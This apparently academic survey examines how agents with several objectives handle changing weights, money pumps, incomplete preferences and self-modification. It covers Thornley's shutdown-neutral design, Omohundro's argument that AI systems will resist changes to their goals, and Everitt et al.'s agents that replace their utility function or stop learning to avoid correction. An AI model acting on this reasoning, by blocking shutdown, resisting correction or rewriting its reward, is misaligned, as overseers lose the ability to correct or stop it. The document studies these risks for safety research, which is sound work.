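Pitis proposes two ways to limit how much the first date's preferences control later choices. Both rely on those preferences giving little weight to the distant future. If the agent plays once and then works for 30 days, the plan is already worth more than 3.00 under the first date's preferences, whatever happens afterwards. The agent can therefore stop following the plan at some point without much loss.

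With N-step commitment, the agent resets its stored numbers to 1 every N steps. In the basic example, it plays once every N days and works on the others. It is still inconsistent, because on the first day it would rather work on all later days, but it reverses that preference once every N days instead of every day.

Under historical discounting, the influence of old weights fades gradually. At each step the agent calculates

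new weight = η × (old weight × γ_i/γ) + (1 − η) × fresh weight

where the fresh weight is the one the objective would get if the agent started again today, and η is a number between 0 and 1. If η is 1, the agent is fully consistent. If η is 0, it starts again every day.

With γ at 0.9 and both fresh weights at 1, the weight of work stays at 1, and the agent plays whenever the weight of play is above 0.6. If η is 0.95, the weight of play falls to 0.58 on the second day and keeps falling, so the agent plays once and then works permanently. If η is 0.7, it plays for two days before it starts working. If η is 0.5, the weight of play never falls below 0.69, and the agent puts off work forever. A small amount of memory therefore doesn't prevent procrastination. The choice of γ also matters, because it affects how heavily the old weights count against the fresh ones.

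Pitis works out a version in which the agent's preferences also change. Over the first ten days, a new objective gradually replaces the original play objective. The new objective has a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards a day of play only if the agent has not played in the previous nine days.

| η | What the agent does | Value by the first day's standards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
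| 0.50 | Plays for 3 days, then every tenth day | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At 0.98, the first day loses only 0.002, and the agent still eventually adapts to its new preferences. But adapting takes more than seven weeks, and for most of that time the agent plays too little by its new standards.

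Researchers who study fair division use a similar device for another purpose. An agent that tries to treat people fairly over time has to remember what each of them has received. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) points out that outcomes may favour different people at different times, which scoring each moment separately can miss. But full totals keep growing, and so does the number of states a learning agent has to cover. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, multiply the remembered totals by a factor below 1 at every step. With a factor of 0.9 and at most 1 unit per step, no total can exceed 10. In their experiments, agents with discounted totals learned fair policies over long periods, while agents with full totals failed.

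Fading memory can bring back the inconsistency that running totals were meant to prevent. Take the earlier agent, which scores plans by the smaller of two totals. It received 4 units for objective 1 on Monday and plans to take 3 units for objective 2 on Tuesday instead of 2 units for each objective. It keeps to this plan if it multiplies Monday's 4 units by more than 0.5, but switches to 2 units for each if it multiplies them by less. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) suggests a rolling window as another way to forget the past, and lists differences in time preference among the open challenges.

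### Weights that follow predictions

Weights may also have to change because principals disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) drops Harsanyi's assumption of shared probabilities and gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, even though they know each other's beliefs.

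If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. This amounts to a bet on the cake's colour, and both prefer it to an even split.

No fixed weights will make the robot carry out the bet once it has seen the cake. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Giving everything to Alice scores 30r, giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and cutting the cake in half scores 20. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always cuts the cake in half. If r is above 2/3, it always gives Alice the whole cake, and if r is below 1/3, it always gives Bob the whole cake. At exactly 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break the tie between giving Alice everything and cutting the cake in half, but Bob would then expect at most 20.

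The bet does maximise a sum with fixed weights if the robot calculates it before seeing the cake. With equal weights, the part of the sum that concerns a red cake is

0.9 × Alice's utility + 0.1 × Bob's utility

because Alice gives this case a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake makes this 27, cutting it in half makes it 20, and giving it to Bob makes it 3. The robot can settle the case of a green cake separately, with the numbers reversed. To do the same after seeing the cake, it has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that this person had given to the colour.

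Critch and Russell prove that this holds in general. Here a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy Pareto-dominates it when each principal judges by their own beliefs. To achieve this, the agent must give principal i a weight proportional to

w_i × (the probability that i's beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed)

and must use each principal's own beliefs, updated on the same observations, to estimate what an action is worth to that principal. The proof first shows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' initial expectations. It then splits that sum by observation, as with the two colours. If all the principals have the same beliefs, their weights change by the same factor, and Harsanyi's fixed weights return as a special case.

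Repeated small disagreements can produce a large difference in weight. Suppose the robot divides a new cake every day, and that Alice always gives red a probability of 0.6 and Bob 0.4. After ten red cakes in a row, Alice's weight is about 58 times Bob's. The effects of discounting and belief also combine, since by the same algebra the agent must multiply each person's weight by both their discount factor and the probability they gave to what happened.

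### Planned shifts and changes of mind

These agents are following their policies even when they may seem to be abandoning their objectives. The robot cared equally about Alice and Bob in the morning, and in the afternoon it gives Alice the whole cake. But before the cake arrived, it already preferred giving Alice all of a red cake to cutting it in half. When it saw the colour, it only learned which part of its policy to apply.

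If the robot had kept its weights equal, it would have been inconsistent. In advance, the bet scores 27 + 27 = 54 and an even split scores 40, so it would take the bet. Once it sees a red cake, an even split still scores 40 but giving everything to Alice scores only 30, so it would go back on the bet.

Millner and Heal prove a matching result for discounting. Changing weights on future utility give the same rankings as fixed weights on lifetime utility, counted from the first date. Past utility is the same in every remaining option, so it drops out of the comparison, leaving only future utility multiplied by the changing weights. The agent can therefore describe its weights as fixed or changing without behaving differently.

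Only the agent's earlier rankings distinguish a planned shift from a change of mind. The agent that follows Pitis's rule already prefers, on the first day, work to play for the second day. An agent that reassesses its weights every morning may also end up with a low weight for play, but its earlier rankings will not have reflected this.

### When the losing side wants to renegotiate

A consistent policy can still leave someone with a reason to break it. When a red cake arrives, Bob gets nothing under the agreement, while splitting the cake evenly would give him 20. Alice would lose 10 by sharing, so she has no reason to agree to an even split unless Bob has some power over the outcome.

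Suppose either of them can switch the robot off, leaving both without cake. If they bargain again and maximise the product of their gains, they will cut the cake in half, for a product of 20 × 20 = 400. If a green cake arrives, Alice has the same power and the result is the same. If both foresee this, the bet is worth 20 to each of them, and neither gains the extra 7.

Critch and Russell acknowledge the problem briefly. They expect such bets to make agreements more attractive as long as the principals remain willing to uphold those agreements after the bets are settled. They leave to future work the case where principals keep some control over the agent. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), which presents an earlier version of the theorem, lists further difficulties. A Pareto-optimal policy may give one side less than it could get without an agreement. Each side also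 has a reason to exaggerate how well it could do alone, and may misreport its beliefs to gain influence over the robot.

A similar conflict can arise inside an agent whose weights follow its discount factors. By the third day, the play objective has a quarter of its original weight. This creates no conflict if each objective is only a term in a sum. But if a component pursues play and has some control over the agent, it could do better from that day on by returning the agent to equal weights.

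### When the agent knows better than its principals

Pitis objects to a later version of this bargain, by Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell, because it leaves the principals worse off if the agent is better informed than they are. Suppose the robot knows that the bakery makes as many red cakes as green ones. It would expect the bet to give each person 15 and an even split to give each 20, but it would still have to carry out the bet. Pitis therefore thinks that designers should try to bring the principals' beliefs together.

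Economists raise a related objection to using the Pareto principle when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob want opposite outcomes and make opposite predictions, and they agree on the bet only because the two disagreements cancel out. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) calls such agreement "spurious unanimity". *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a decision-maker whose experts all put the same value on an option, but hold such different beliefs that she doubts whether any of them can be trusted, so she picks a safe alternative.

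Critch's defence is that the parties must want to share the robot. If Alice and Bob each expect 27 from one robot and 20 from another, they will choose the first, and if no shared robot is attractive enough, they may build competing ones. This explains why they would sign the agreement but doesn't show that the agreement is good for them. The robot could also tell them about the bakery before they sign. If they believed it, they would no longer disagree, and fixed weights would be enough. Critch and Russell apply their theorem only to disagreements that remain after such exchanges. Pitis's objection therefore matters most when the principals don't trust the agent's information, or when the agent learns something relevant after they have signed.

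A single agent that pursues its own objectives usually has one set of beliefs, so its weights have to change only if its discount factors differ. Critch describes a possible exception, a person who holds several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values. If this person follows the theorem, values gain influence when the beliefs that come with them predict events well. Critch suggests that this might feel to the person like finding the answer to a moral question.

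## Money pumps and components that can veto

An agent that reverses its choices may have changeable tastes rather than be making a mistake. The usual argument that its preferences are defective is that other people could exploit them. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as can happen when its components decide by majority vote, and will pay 1 unit for any trade that gets it something it prefers. It starts with A. A dealer offers it C for A and 1 unit, then B for C and 1 unit, and then A for B and 1 unit. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with A again but 3 units poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

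According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes developed this argument in 1955. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tells it as the story of a dean who charges a new professor $20 for each change of contract. The professor weighs prestige against salary, much as Jay weighs interest against pay.

Present bias can have a similar effect, even when the agent's ranking on any one day contains no cycle. Suppose the agent that counts everything that isn't immediate at half value owns a claim to 10 units on Tuesday. On Monday it pays 1 unit to exchange this for a claim to 15 units on Wednesday. On Tuesday, when the 10 units are immediate, it pays another unit to change back, so it ends up with its original 10 units but has paid 2 units for the exchanges.

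### What the argument assumes

Both agents follow their current preferences at every step, don't foresee the later offers, and count the final result as a loss. Each preference must also be strong enough that the agent would pay 1 unit to satisfy it. Gustafsson thinks the exact price hardly matters, because an agent that prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay something for it, and the dealer can charge less than 1 unit.

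The agent might not count the result as a loss. If it enjoys trading enough, an afternoon of trading may be worth 3 units. It might also distinguish between "A at a price" and "A at a price when I could have kept A for nothing", and rank the second below B. It would then refuse the last trade. Gustafsson objects that, without limits on such distinctions, any series of choices would count as rational. He lets an agent treat two outcomes as different only if it could rationally prefer one to the other. The disagreement is then about what an agent can rationally care about, and someone who thinks missed opportunities matter need not accept his answer.

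An agent can also lose by its own standards without a dealer. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. At the top he has $10 million and is in excruciating pain, and he would rather have stopped at 0. He has two lasting objectives, money and comfort, and his preferences between neighbouring settings never change.

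### Dealers who can exploit foresight

Foresight stops the simplest pump. Suppose the agent knows that the dealer will make the three offers in order and leave as soon as it refuses one. It can use backward induction, working back from the last choice. At the third offer it would hold B and would pay for A. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A at a total price of 3, while refusing it means keeping C at a price of 1. The agent prefers C to A, so it would refuse the second offer. It therefore accepts the first offer, which gets it C for 1 unit, and stops there, having paid only for something it wanted.

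Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that works on such an agent if the dealer is persistent. In Gustafsson's version, the dealer makes three offers and repeats any refused offer. If the agent accepts C first, it can then take B and A, for 3 units in total, or refuse B once and take it at the last offer, for 2 units in total. It prefers A to B, so accepting C leads to A for 3 units. If it refuses C first, it can take C at the second offer and B at the third, for 2 units, or refuse again and take only C, for 1 unit. It prefers B to C, so refusing leads to B for 2 units. The first choice is therefore between A for 3 units and B for 2. The agent prefers A, so it accepts every offer and pays 3 units for what it already had.

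This reasoning requires the agent to predict what it would do after refusing an offer it should have accepted. It assumes that the agent would still choose rationally, and expect to, despite that mistake. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, avoids this assumption with a pump in which every recommended choice ends the dealing. The dealer first asks for 1 unit to go away. If the agent refuses, he offers to swap A for B, and if it refuses again, he offers to swap A for C. The agent would take C at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A minus 1 unit and B, so the agent pays the dealer to leave. It could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

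A dealer can threaten the present-biased agent in the same way. Suppose the agent is due 15 units on Wednesday, and the dealer will offer on Tuesday to exchange them for 10 units at once, less a fee of 1. The agent knows it will accept, because on Tuesday it will value the 15 units at only 7.5, less than the 9 it would get immediately. On Monday, however, it values 9 units on Tuesday at 4.5 and 15 units on Wednesday at 7.5, so the exchange would make it worse off by 3. It will therefore pay the dealer 2 units on Monday to stay away, although it could keep the 15 without paying by refusing the exchange on Tuesday.

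One might defend the agent by pointing out that on Monday it can't make itself refuse on Tuesday. Gustafsson gives a similar defence of the cyclic agent and accepts that its first choice is reasonable given its preferences. He blames the preferences, because they prevent it from relying on its later choices. He also doesn't think it matters that people seldom meet such dealers, since an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on luck.

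These pumps still depend on the premise that the agent follows its current preferences at every step. Gustafsson's version of this premise is Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the options an agent can still reach should affect its choice. Philosophers call it resolute choice when an agent carries out a plan against its current preferences. Such an agent violates Decision-Tree Separability and can refuse all the offers.

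### A committee that stays where it is

An agent with several objectives may also have gaps in its preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kay can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month course in oil painting. If she thought them equally good, adding a day to the holiday would make her prefer it. But she can't rank a seven-day holiday against the course either, so her preferences are incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out when such examples reveal incompleteness, and conclude that the examples need not show any problem for rational choice.

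In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes such an agent as a committee whose members must all approve any change. One member cares only about having pepperoni on a pizza, and the other cares only about having mushrooms. The committee will trade a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping. Once it has a pizza with one topping, the member who wants that topping vetoes a swap for the other, but the committee will still accept a pizza with both.

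A dealer can't exploit this committee. Suppose both members also care about money. Each approves a trade only if it will be at least as well off afterwards, so no series of approved trades can leave either one worse off than at the start. Ending up with the original pizza and less money would make both worse off, so at least one of them must veto a trade before that happens.

The committee can keep pepperoni one day and mushroom the next without any change in its members' rankings, because it started with a different topping each day. An outsider might wrongly conclude that its preferences had reversed. Wentworth shows that a large enough committee can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite number of options. He also suggests that people behave roughly like such committees. That fits someone who refuses to trade off certain values, but a committee whose members' rankings are fixed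 can't explain the traveller who prefers sleep in the afternoon and the film at night.

### Abraham turns back

In a case from the philosopher John Broome, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, an agent with a gap in its preferences does worse than the committee. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Abraham can't rank obeying God against saving his son, so he may reasonably set out. At the foot of the mountain he can't rank the sacrifice against turning back, so he may also reasonably turn back. But by then he has badly damaged his son's trust, so turning back is definitely worse than never having set out. Abraham reaches this worse outcome through two choices that each seemed permissible.

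When neither option is better, the committee keeps what it has, whereas Abraham feels free to choose either. Suppose Abraham had two components with vetoes, one that favours obedience and one that favours protecting Isaac. If staying at home is the default, the protective component blocks the journey. If he is already travelling and going on is the default, the obedient component blocks the return. Neither default would let him set out and then turn back. The committee's default is the pizza it already has, but the default is less obvious for a man on a journey.

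The dealer can try to exploit the same pattern by offering B for A, then A minus 1 unit for B. An agent whose gap between A and B is too wide for 1 unit to close may accept both offers, but it may also stop at B, so the dealer can't count on a profit. Gustafsson therefore designed a pump that he thinks such an agent must go along with. It has four offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealing.

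| Offer | Result if the agent accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minus 1 unit |
| 2 | A minus 2 units |
| 3 | B |
| 4 | B minus 1 unit |

Suppose the agent has no preference between A and B, even if either is reduced by 1 or 2 units. If it refuses all four offers, it keeps A. Gustafsson's argument uses a principle of precaution: an agent should avoid a path that might lead to something worse than an available alternative and can't lead to anything better.

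Refusing the third offer could leave the agent with B minus 1 unit, which it might accept at the fourth offer. The best result it could get by refusing is A, which it doesn't prefer to B, so by the principle it would accept the third offer. The second offer would therefore be a choice between A minus 2 units and B, and the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer thus risks A minus 2 units, and the only other result is B, which the agent doesn't prefer to A minus 1 unit. So it accepts the first offer and pays 1 unit, although it could have kept A without paying.

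The principle of precaution is the weak point of the argument. The agent pays because it might later make a bad choice, even though its preferences would not compel it to make that choice.

### Remembering what one has turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that the agent rule out the bad choice by never choosing anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. An agent that refuses A minus 1 unit will then also refuse A minus 2 units, and one that refuses B will also refuse B minus 1 unit. The agent can therefore safely turn down all four offers and keep A. If Abraham followed this policy, he would not turn back at the foot of the mountain, because he had already turned down the better option of staying at home.

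Thornley argues that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent foresees its options and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, where Y is worse than X. The policy requires it to choose Z, which would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent with foresight wouldn't have turned down X to choose between two worse options.

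Gustafsson would reject the policy because it makes past options matter. Once A is unavailable, he regards having passed it up as a sunk cost that should not affect the choice between A minus 1 unit and B. But a preferential gap leaves the agent free to choose either, and remembering A only helps it decide. Decision-Tree Separability is therefore harder to defend here than in cases where memory would override a clear preference.

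Thornley's policy is part of a wider criticism of claims about advanced AI. Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy. Thornley denies that any theorem proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links the four axioms to expected utility, but it contains nothing about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does cover them, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments, which concern losing bets, restrict only an agent's beliefs.

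Money-pump arguments come closer, but they rely on disputable premises, and Thornley notes that Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness. Gustafsson also asks what rationality requires, while the claim about AI is a prediction of how capable systems will behave. Whether Thornley's policy is ideally rational matters little for that prediction, as long as a capable system could follow it.

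### A contract between vetoing components

A committee that vetoes every loss can avoid exploitation, but it may also miss gains. After discussions with a colleague, Wentworth changed his mind about committees for this reason. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that members with vetoes would do better by signing a contract that completes their joint preferences. Their example is two friends who have to share a pizza.

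| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Under the contract, each gives up that veto. The pair then has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

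Suppose half the time they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. Without the contract they always keep what they have, so David averages 2 and John 1.5. With it they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, so David averages 2.5 and John 2.

The contract's terms have to depend on how common each swap is. Suppose they start with anchovy three quarters of the time. Without a contract, David averages 2.5 and John 1.25. If both give up their vetoes, David's average falls to 2.25, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery in which David loses his veto with a probability of only one in three. Each swap then happens equally often on average, so the pair has anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's average rises to 2.75 and John's to 1.5.

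Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a lottery is available whenever the agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either of them. If no three options are related this way, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences. They conclude that agents with significant gaps in their preferences have an incentive to turn themselves into utility maximisers.

The argument is presented as a sketch, along with several of its problems. The friends think only about the next pizza when they trade, but about all their future pizzas when they sign the contract. If they disagree about which swaps are likely, they may find no terms that suit both, although they might then gain from bets. If they do plan ahead while trading, the value of a topping depends on how much time they have left to exchange it, so they would have to agree on a policy rather than a fixed ranking.

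The contract also has to bind its members. If David loses the lottery, he expects an average of 2.25, less than the 2.5 he had with his veto, so he would like the veto back. Bob is in the same position when the red cake arrives. Unless something holds David to the agreement, John has little reason to sign it, and if the members of a committee keep their vetoes, its preferences may stay incomplete even though all of them could gain from the contract.

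### Choosing between whole plans

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that one agent can get these gains without filling the gaps in its preferences. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has the agent compare whole plans. The agent first sets aside any plan that isn't acceptable now. It may then pick any remaining plan that wasn't worse, at an earlier point, than another remaining plan. In the first version of the pizza example, accepting both swaps is better for both friends than refusing both, so an agent that compares plans in advance won't plan to refuse both, and it needs no contract.

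The rule adapts one that Bradley proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley argues that rational preferences don't have to be complete or transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference. Petersen proves that the rule prevents sure losses and missed sure gains for agents that meet this condition. The proofs cover agents that make a new plan at every step and agents that use backward induction, including cases with uncertainty. Some of the results for uncertain cases assume that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

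An agent that avoids dominated plans might still end up behaving as if its preferences were complete, a possibility Petersen calls "trammelling". Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will go, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Following a plan it picked arbitrarily doesn't mean the mule has acquired a preference for hay.

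The case is harder when options appear that the agent hadn't thought of, because having turned down one option may stop it from choosing another. Petersen proves a limit on this effect for cases without chance events. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can rank any two options within a group but no two from different groups. Then, however many choices the agent faces, the number of options it still chooses between arbitrarily never falls below the number of groups.

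A commenter on Petersen's article objected that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". The agent may choose its plan arbitrarily, but from then on it acts as if it had complete preferences that favour the plan. This makes no difference for the mule, but it matters much more if the plan concerns whether people can switch the agent off.

### An agent that doesn't resist shutdown

Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences to design an AI agent that is useful but has no reason to stop people from shutting it down. The agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length. For any given shutdown time, it should prefer to have done more work by then. But it should have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, so it has no reason to use resources to change the time.

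Indifference wouldn't serve this purpose, because it creates two problems that a gap avoids. Suppose the agent is indifferent between producing 10 units in a short history and producing 10 in a long one. If it could produce 11 in the long history, it would prefer that and have a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose instead that it is indifferent between every short history and every long one. It would then be indifferent between producing 10 units and producing 11 in a short history, because it ranks both equal to the same long one, and it would have no reason to do useful work.

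But if Wentworth and Lorell are right about contracts, such a gap may not last. A component that gains from late shutdown could let another component have early shutdown in some situations in return for preventing shutdown in others. Both might gain, and the agent would then have a reason to interfere with the button. Petersen's results weaken this threat, since an agent that compares plans doesn't need such a contract to avoid dominated outcomes.

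They don't remove the critic's worry. Once turned on, the agent might choose a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop its operators from pressing it. A gap gives the agent no reason to choose or avoid this plan. The designer could give it a reason to avoid the plan if interference always reduced output. Suppose the agent produces 10 units before an early shutdown or 20 before a late one, and blocking the button reduces output by 1 unit either way. Blocking makes a late shutdown more likely but reduces output to 9 or 19 units. An agent that compares only histories of the same length, and ignores the change in their probabilities, leaves the button alone. This protection fails if blocking the button leaves output before a given shutdown date unchanged or increases it.

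Recent work has also looked for a solution in other assumptions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a robot whose utility is the sum of one value for its task and another for how it responds to shutdown. Such a robot can be both useful and willing to shut down only if it prefers to shut down when its user tells it to and to stay on when its user tells it to stay on. The paper also drops the continuity assumption and ranks the utilities in strict priority order, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh obeying the instruction.

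*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the premises of a theorem Thornley published in 2024. Under those premises, an agent that can influence its shutdown button will act only on its preferences between the resulting lotteries. Many agents would then prevent shutdown, because they expect to do more good if they keep running. The premises include transitive preferences, backward induction and rankings that don't depend on which other options are available. Another premise is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of its results. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent that objects to tampering in itself, even if its preferences are complete.

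## When objectives are added, dropped or revised

An agent can also abandon a plan because it no longer has the objective that the plan served. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife's consent will allow him to revoke. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind, and tells her to regard a husband without these ideals as someone else.

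Like Schelling's traveller, the young Russian foresees a change in his preferences and wants to block its effects. But the traveller's wish to watch the film is gone by morning, while the Russian may hold his new views for the rest of his life. Parfit contrasts the Russian with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction impairs the smoker's judgement. The Russian's judgement is unimpaired when he is a middle-aged landowner, and most people believe that someone of sound mind can release others from promises they made to him.

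The wife can therefore keep refusing only if she thinks she made her promise to somebody else. Parfit explores a view of identity on which a person's survival over time consists of connections of memory, character and intention, which can be strong or weak, like the connections between periods in a nation's history. If they are weak enough, she can see the landowner as a later self of the man she married. Only the earlier self could release her from the promise, and he no longer exists.

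Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this reasoning against the young man. Parfit also finds it plausible that a promise can bind only the self who makes it. If the landowner is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the landowner's inheritance. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over some twenty years, so her promise may no longer bind her. The man also keeps many of his memories and traits when he loses his socialism, which should give him some right to release her from the promise. Dividing a life into successive selves explains why the wife feels torn, but it doesn't give the earlier self more authority than the later one.

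### Why an agent would protect its objectives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems, much like the young Russian, will protect their utility functions from modification unless their designers take steps to prevent it. His argument has four premises.

1. The agent chooses actions by their expected results, and judges those results by its present utility function.
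2. Its later actions will depend on the utility function it has then.
3. If that function is different, its later actions will usually achieve less by the standards of the present one.
4. The agent can foresee this, and it can influence whether its utility function changes.

The agent will therefore usually try to prevent the change. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a robot that values only chess. If someone tries to make it value checkers too, it will resist, because it would then play less chess.

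The third premise has exceptions. Suppose the robot can play only 10 more games before it has to shut down. A marketer offers to pay for 100 more hours of running time if the robot adopts the goal of promoting a product, which would take up half of those hours. At a game an hour, the robot would play 50 games instead of 10, so it accepts. Self-Aware Systems mentions a similar bargain with a marketer, and suggests that a defeated military system would accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones rather than be destroyed. In each case the agent still judges the change by its present goals.

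The argument has a more serious gap when agents are already inconsistent. Pitis's procrastinator would like to start work tomorrow but knows that it will play again instead. If it could rewrite its own weights, it would reduce the weight on play from tomorrow onwards. It satisfies every premise but the third, because leaving tomorrow's rule unchanged would serve today's ranking worse than replacing it. An inconsistent agent therefore has a reason to revise its objectives, much as other agents have a reason to bind themselves, and Omohundro's conclusion applies most clearly to agents that are consistent over time.

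### Three ways of valuing a changed future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. In their model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. Let u_t be the agent's function at step t, h_k the history up to and including step k, and γ the discount factor. The agent could value its future in either of two ways:

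expected sum of γᵏ⁻ᵗ × u_{k+1}(h_k), for all k from t onwards

expected sum of γᵏ⁻ᵗ × u_t(h_k), for all k from t onwards

Everitt and colleagues call an agent "hedonistic" if it uses the first formula, judging each future step by the function it will have by then. An agent that uses the second formula judges every step by its present function, but it must also predict its own behaviour. A "realistic" agent takes into account that a new function will change its behaviour, while an "ignorant" agent expects to behave as before.

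Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent's average reward per move is 0.6 while it tries to win but only 0.1 once it stops trying. The table compares keeping the function with replacing it now while still making one more good move.

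| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent expects a full score at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent sees no difference, because it assumes it will keep playing well. The realistic agent expects one good move followed by careless ones, which together are worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 under its present function.

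Everitt and colleagues prove all three results in general. For a hedonistic agent, adopting the function that always returns 1 is optimal after any history. An ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will do equally well by its original function in the situations that arise. It can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to compute faster. The new policy might act badly in situations the agent never reaches.

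The ignorant agent makes the same kind of mistake as the Pac-Boy components, and the realistic agent avoids it by following Strotz's advice.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it. Everitt and colleagues removed this restriction, so their theorem covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. But they assume the agent knows exactly which actions modify it, and they leave how it would learn this to future work.

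A realistic agent will resist correction of its original function even if the designers made a mistake in it. If they intended the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent has a reason to stop learning. The designers could try to avoid this by giving the agent a fixed objective, such as doing what its user wants, and letting it learn what that is. New evidence would then change its actions but not its objective, just as a cancelled flight changes the traveller's bedtime but not her policy.

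### When components disagree about a change

In a 2008 talk on the same argument, which Self-Aware Systems later posted online, Omohundro noted that realistic goals conflict. A machine that plays both chess and checkers has to weigh one against the other, and he proposed a utility function to do this. The argument for goal preservation then applies to the combined function, but not necessarily to each goal within it.

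Suppose the traveller can go straight to bed, watch a long film or watch a short one. Going to bed scores 6 for rest and 0 for amusement, the long film scores 0 and 5, and the short film scores 4 and 4. With equal weights she watches the short film, for a total of 8. If she stopped caring about amusement, she would go to bed, which scores only 6 under her present weights. Judged by the combined function, she should therefore keep both objectives. But the component that pursues rest would gain 2 if she dropped amusement, and the one that pursues amusement would lose 4.

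The outcome depends on who can authorise the change. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of its objectives would reject it, and so would a committee whose members have vetoes. But if control passes back and forth, each component has a reason to remove the other while it can. The digger could end the daily cycle of digging and filling by deleting the filler's objective on the first day, which would make the agent consistent only by removing one of its objectives.

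A patient component has more reason to start such a fight than an impatient one. If removing a rival takes 2 units today and brings 0.5 a day from tomorrow, the benefit is worth 4.5 at a discount factor of 0.9 but only 0.5 at a factor of 0.5, so only the patient component would remove its rival. This favours the patient objective, as do the changing weights that keep an agent consistent, although here nobody has agreed to those weights in advance.

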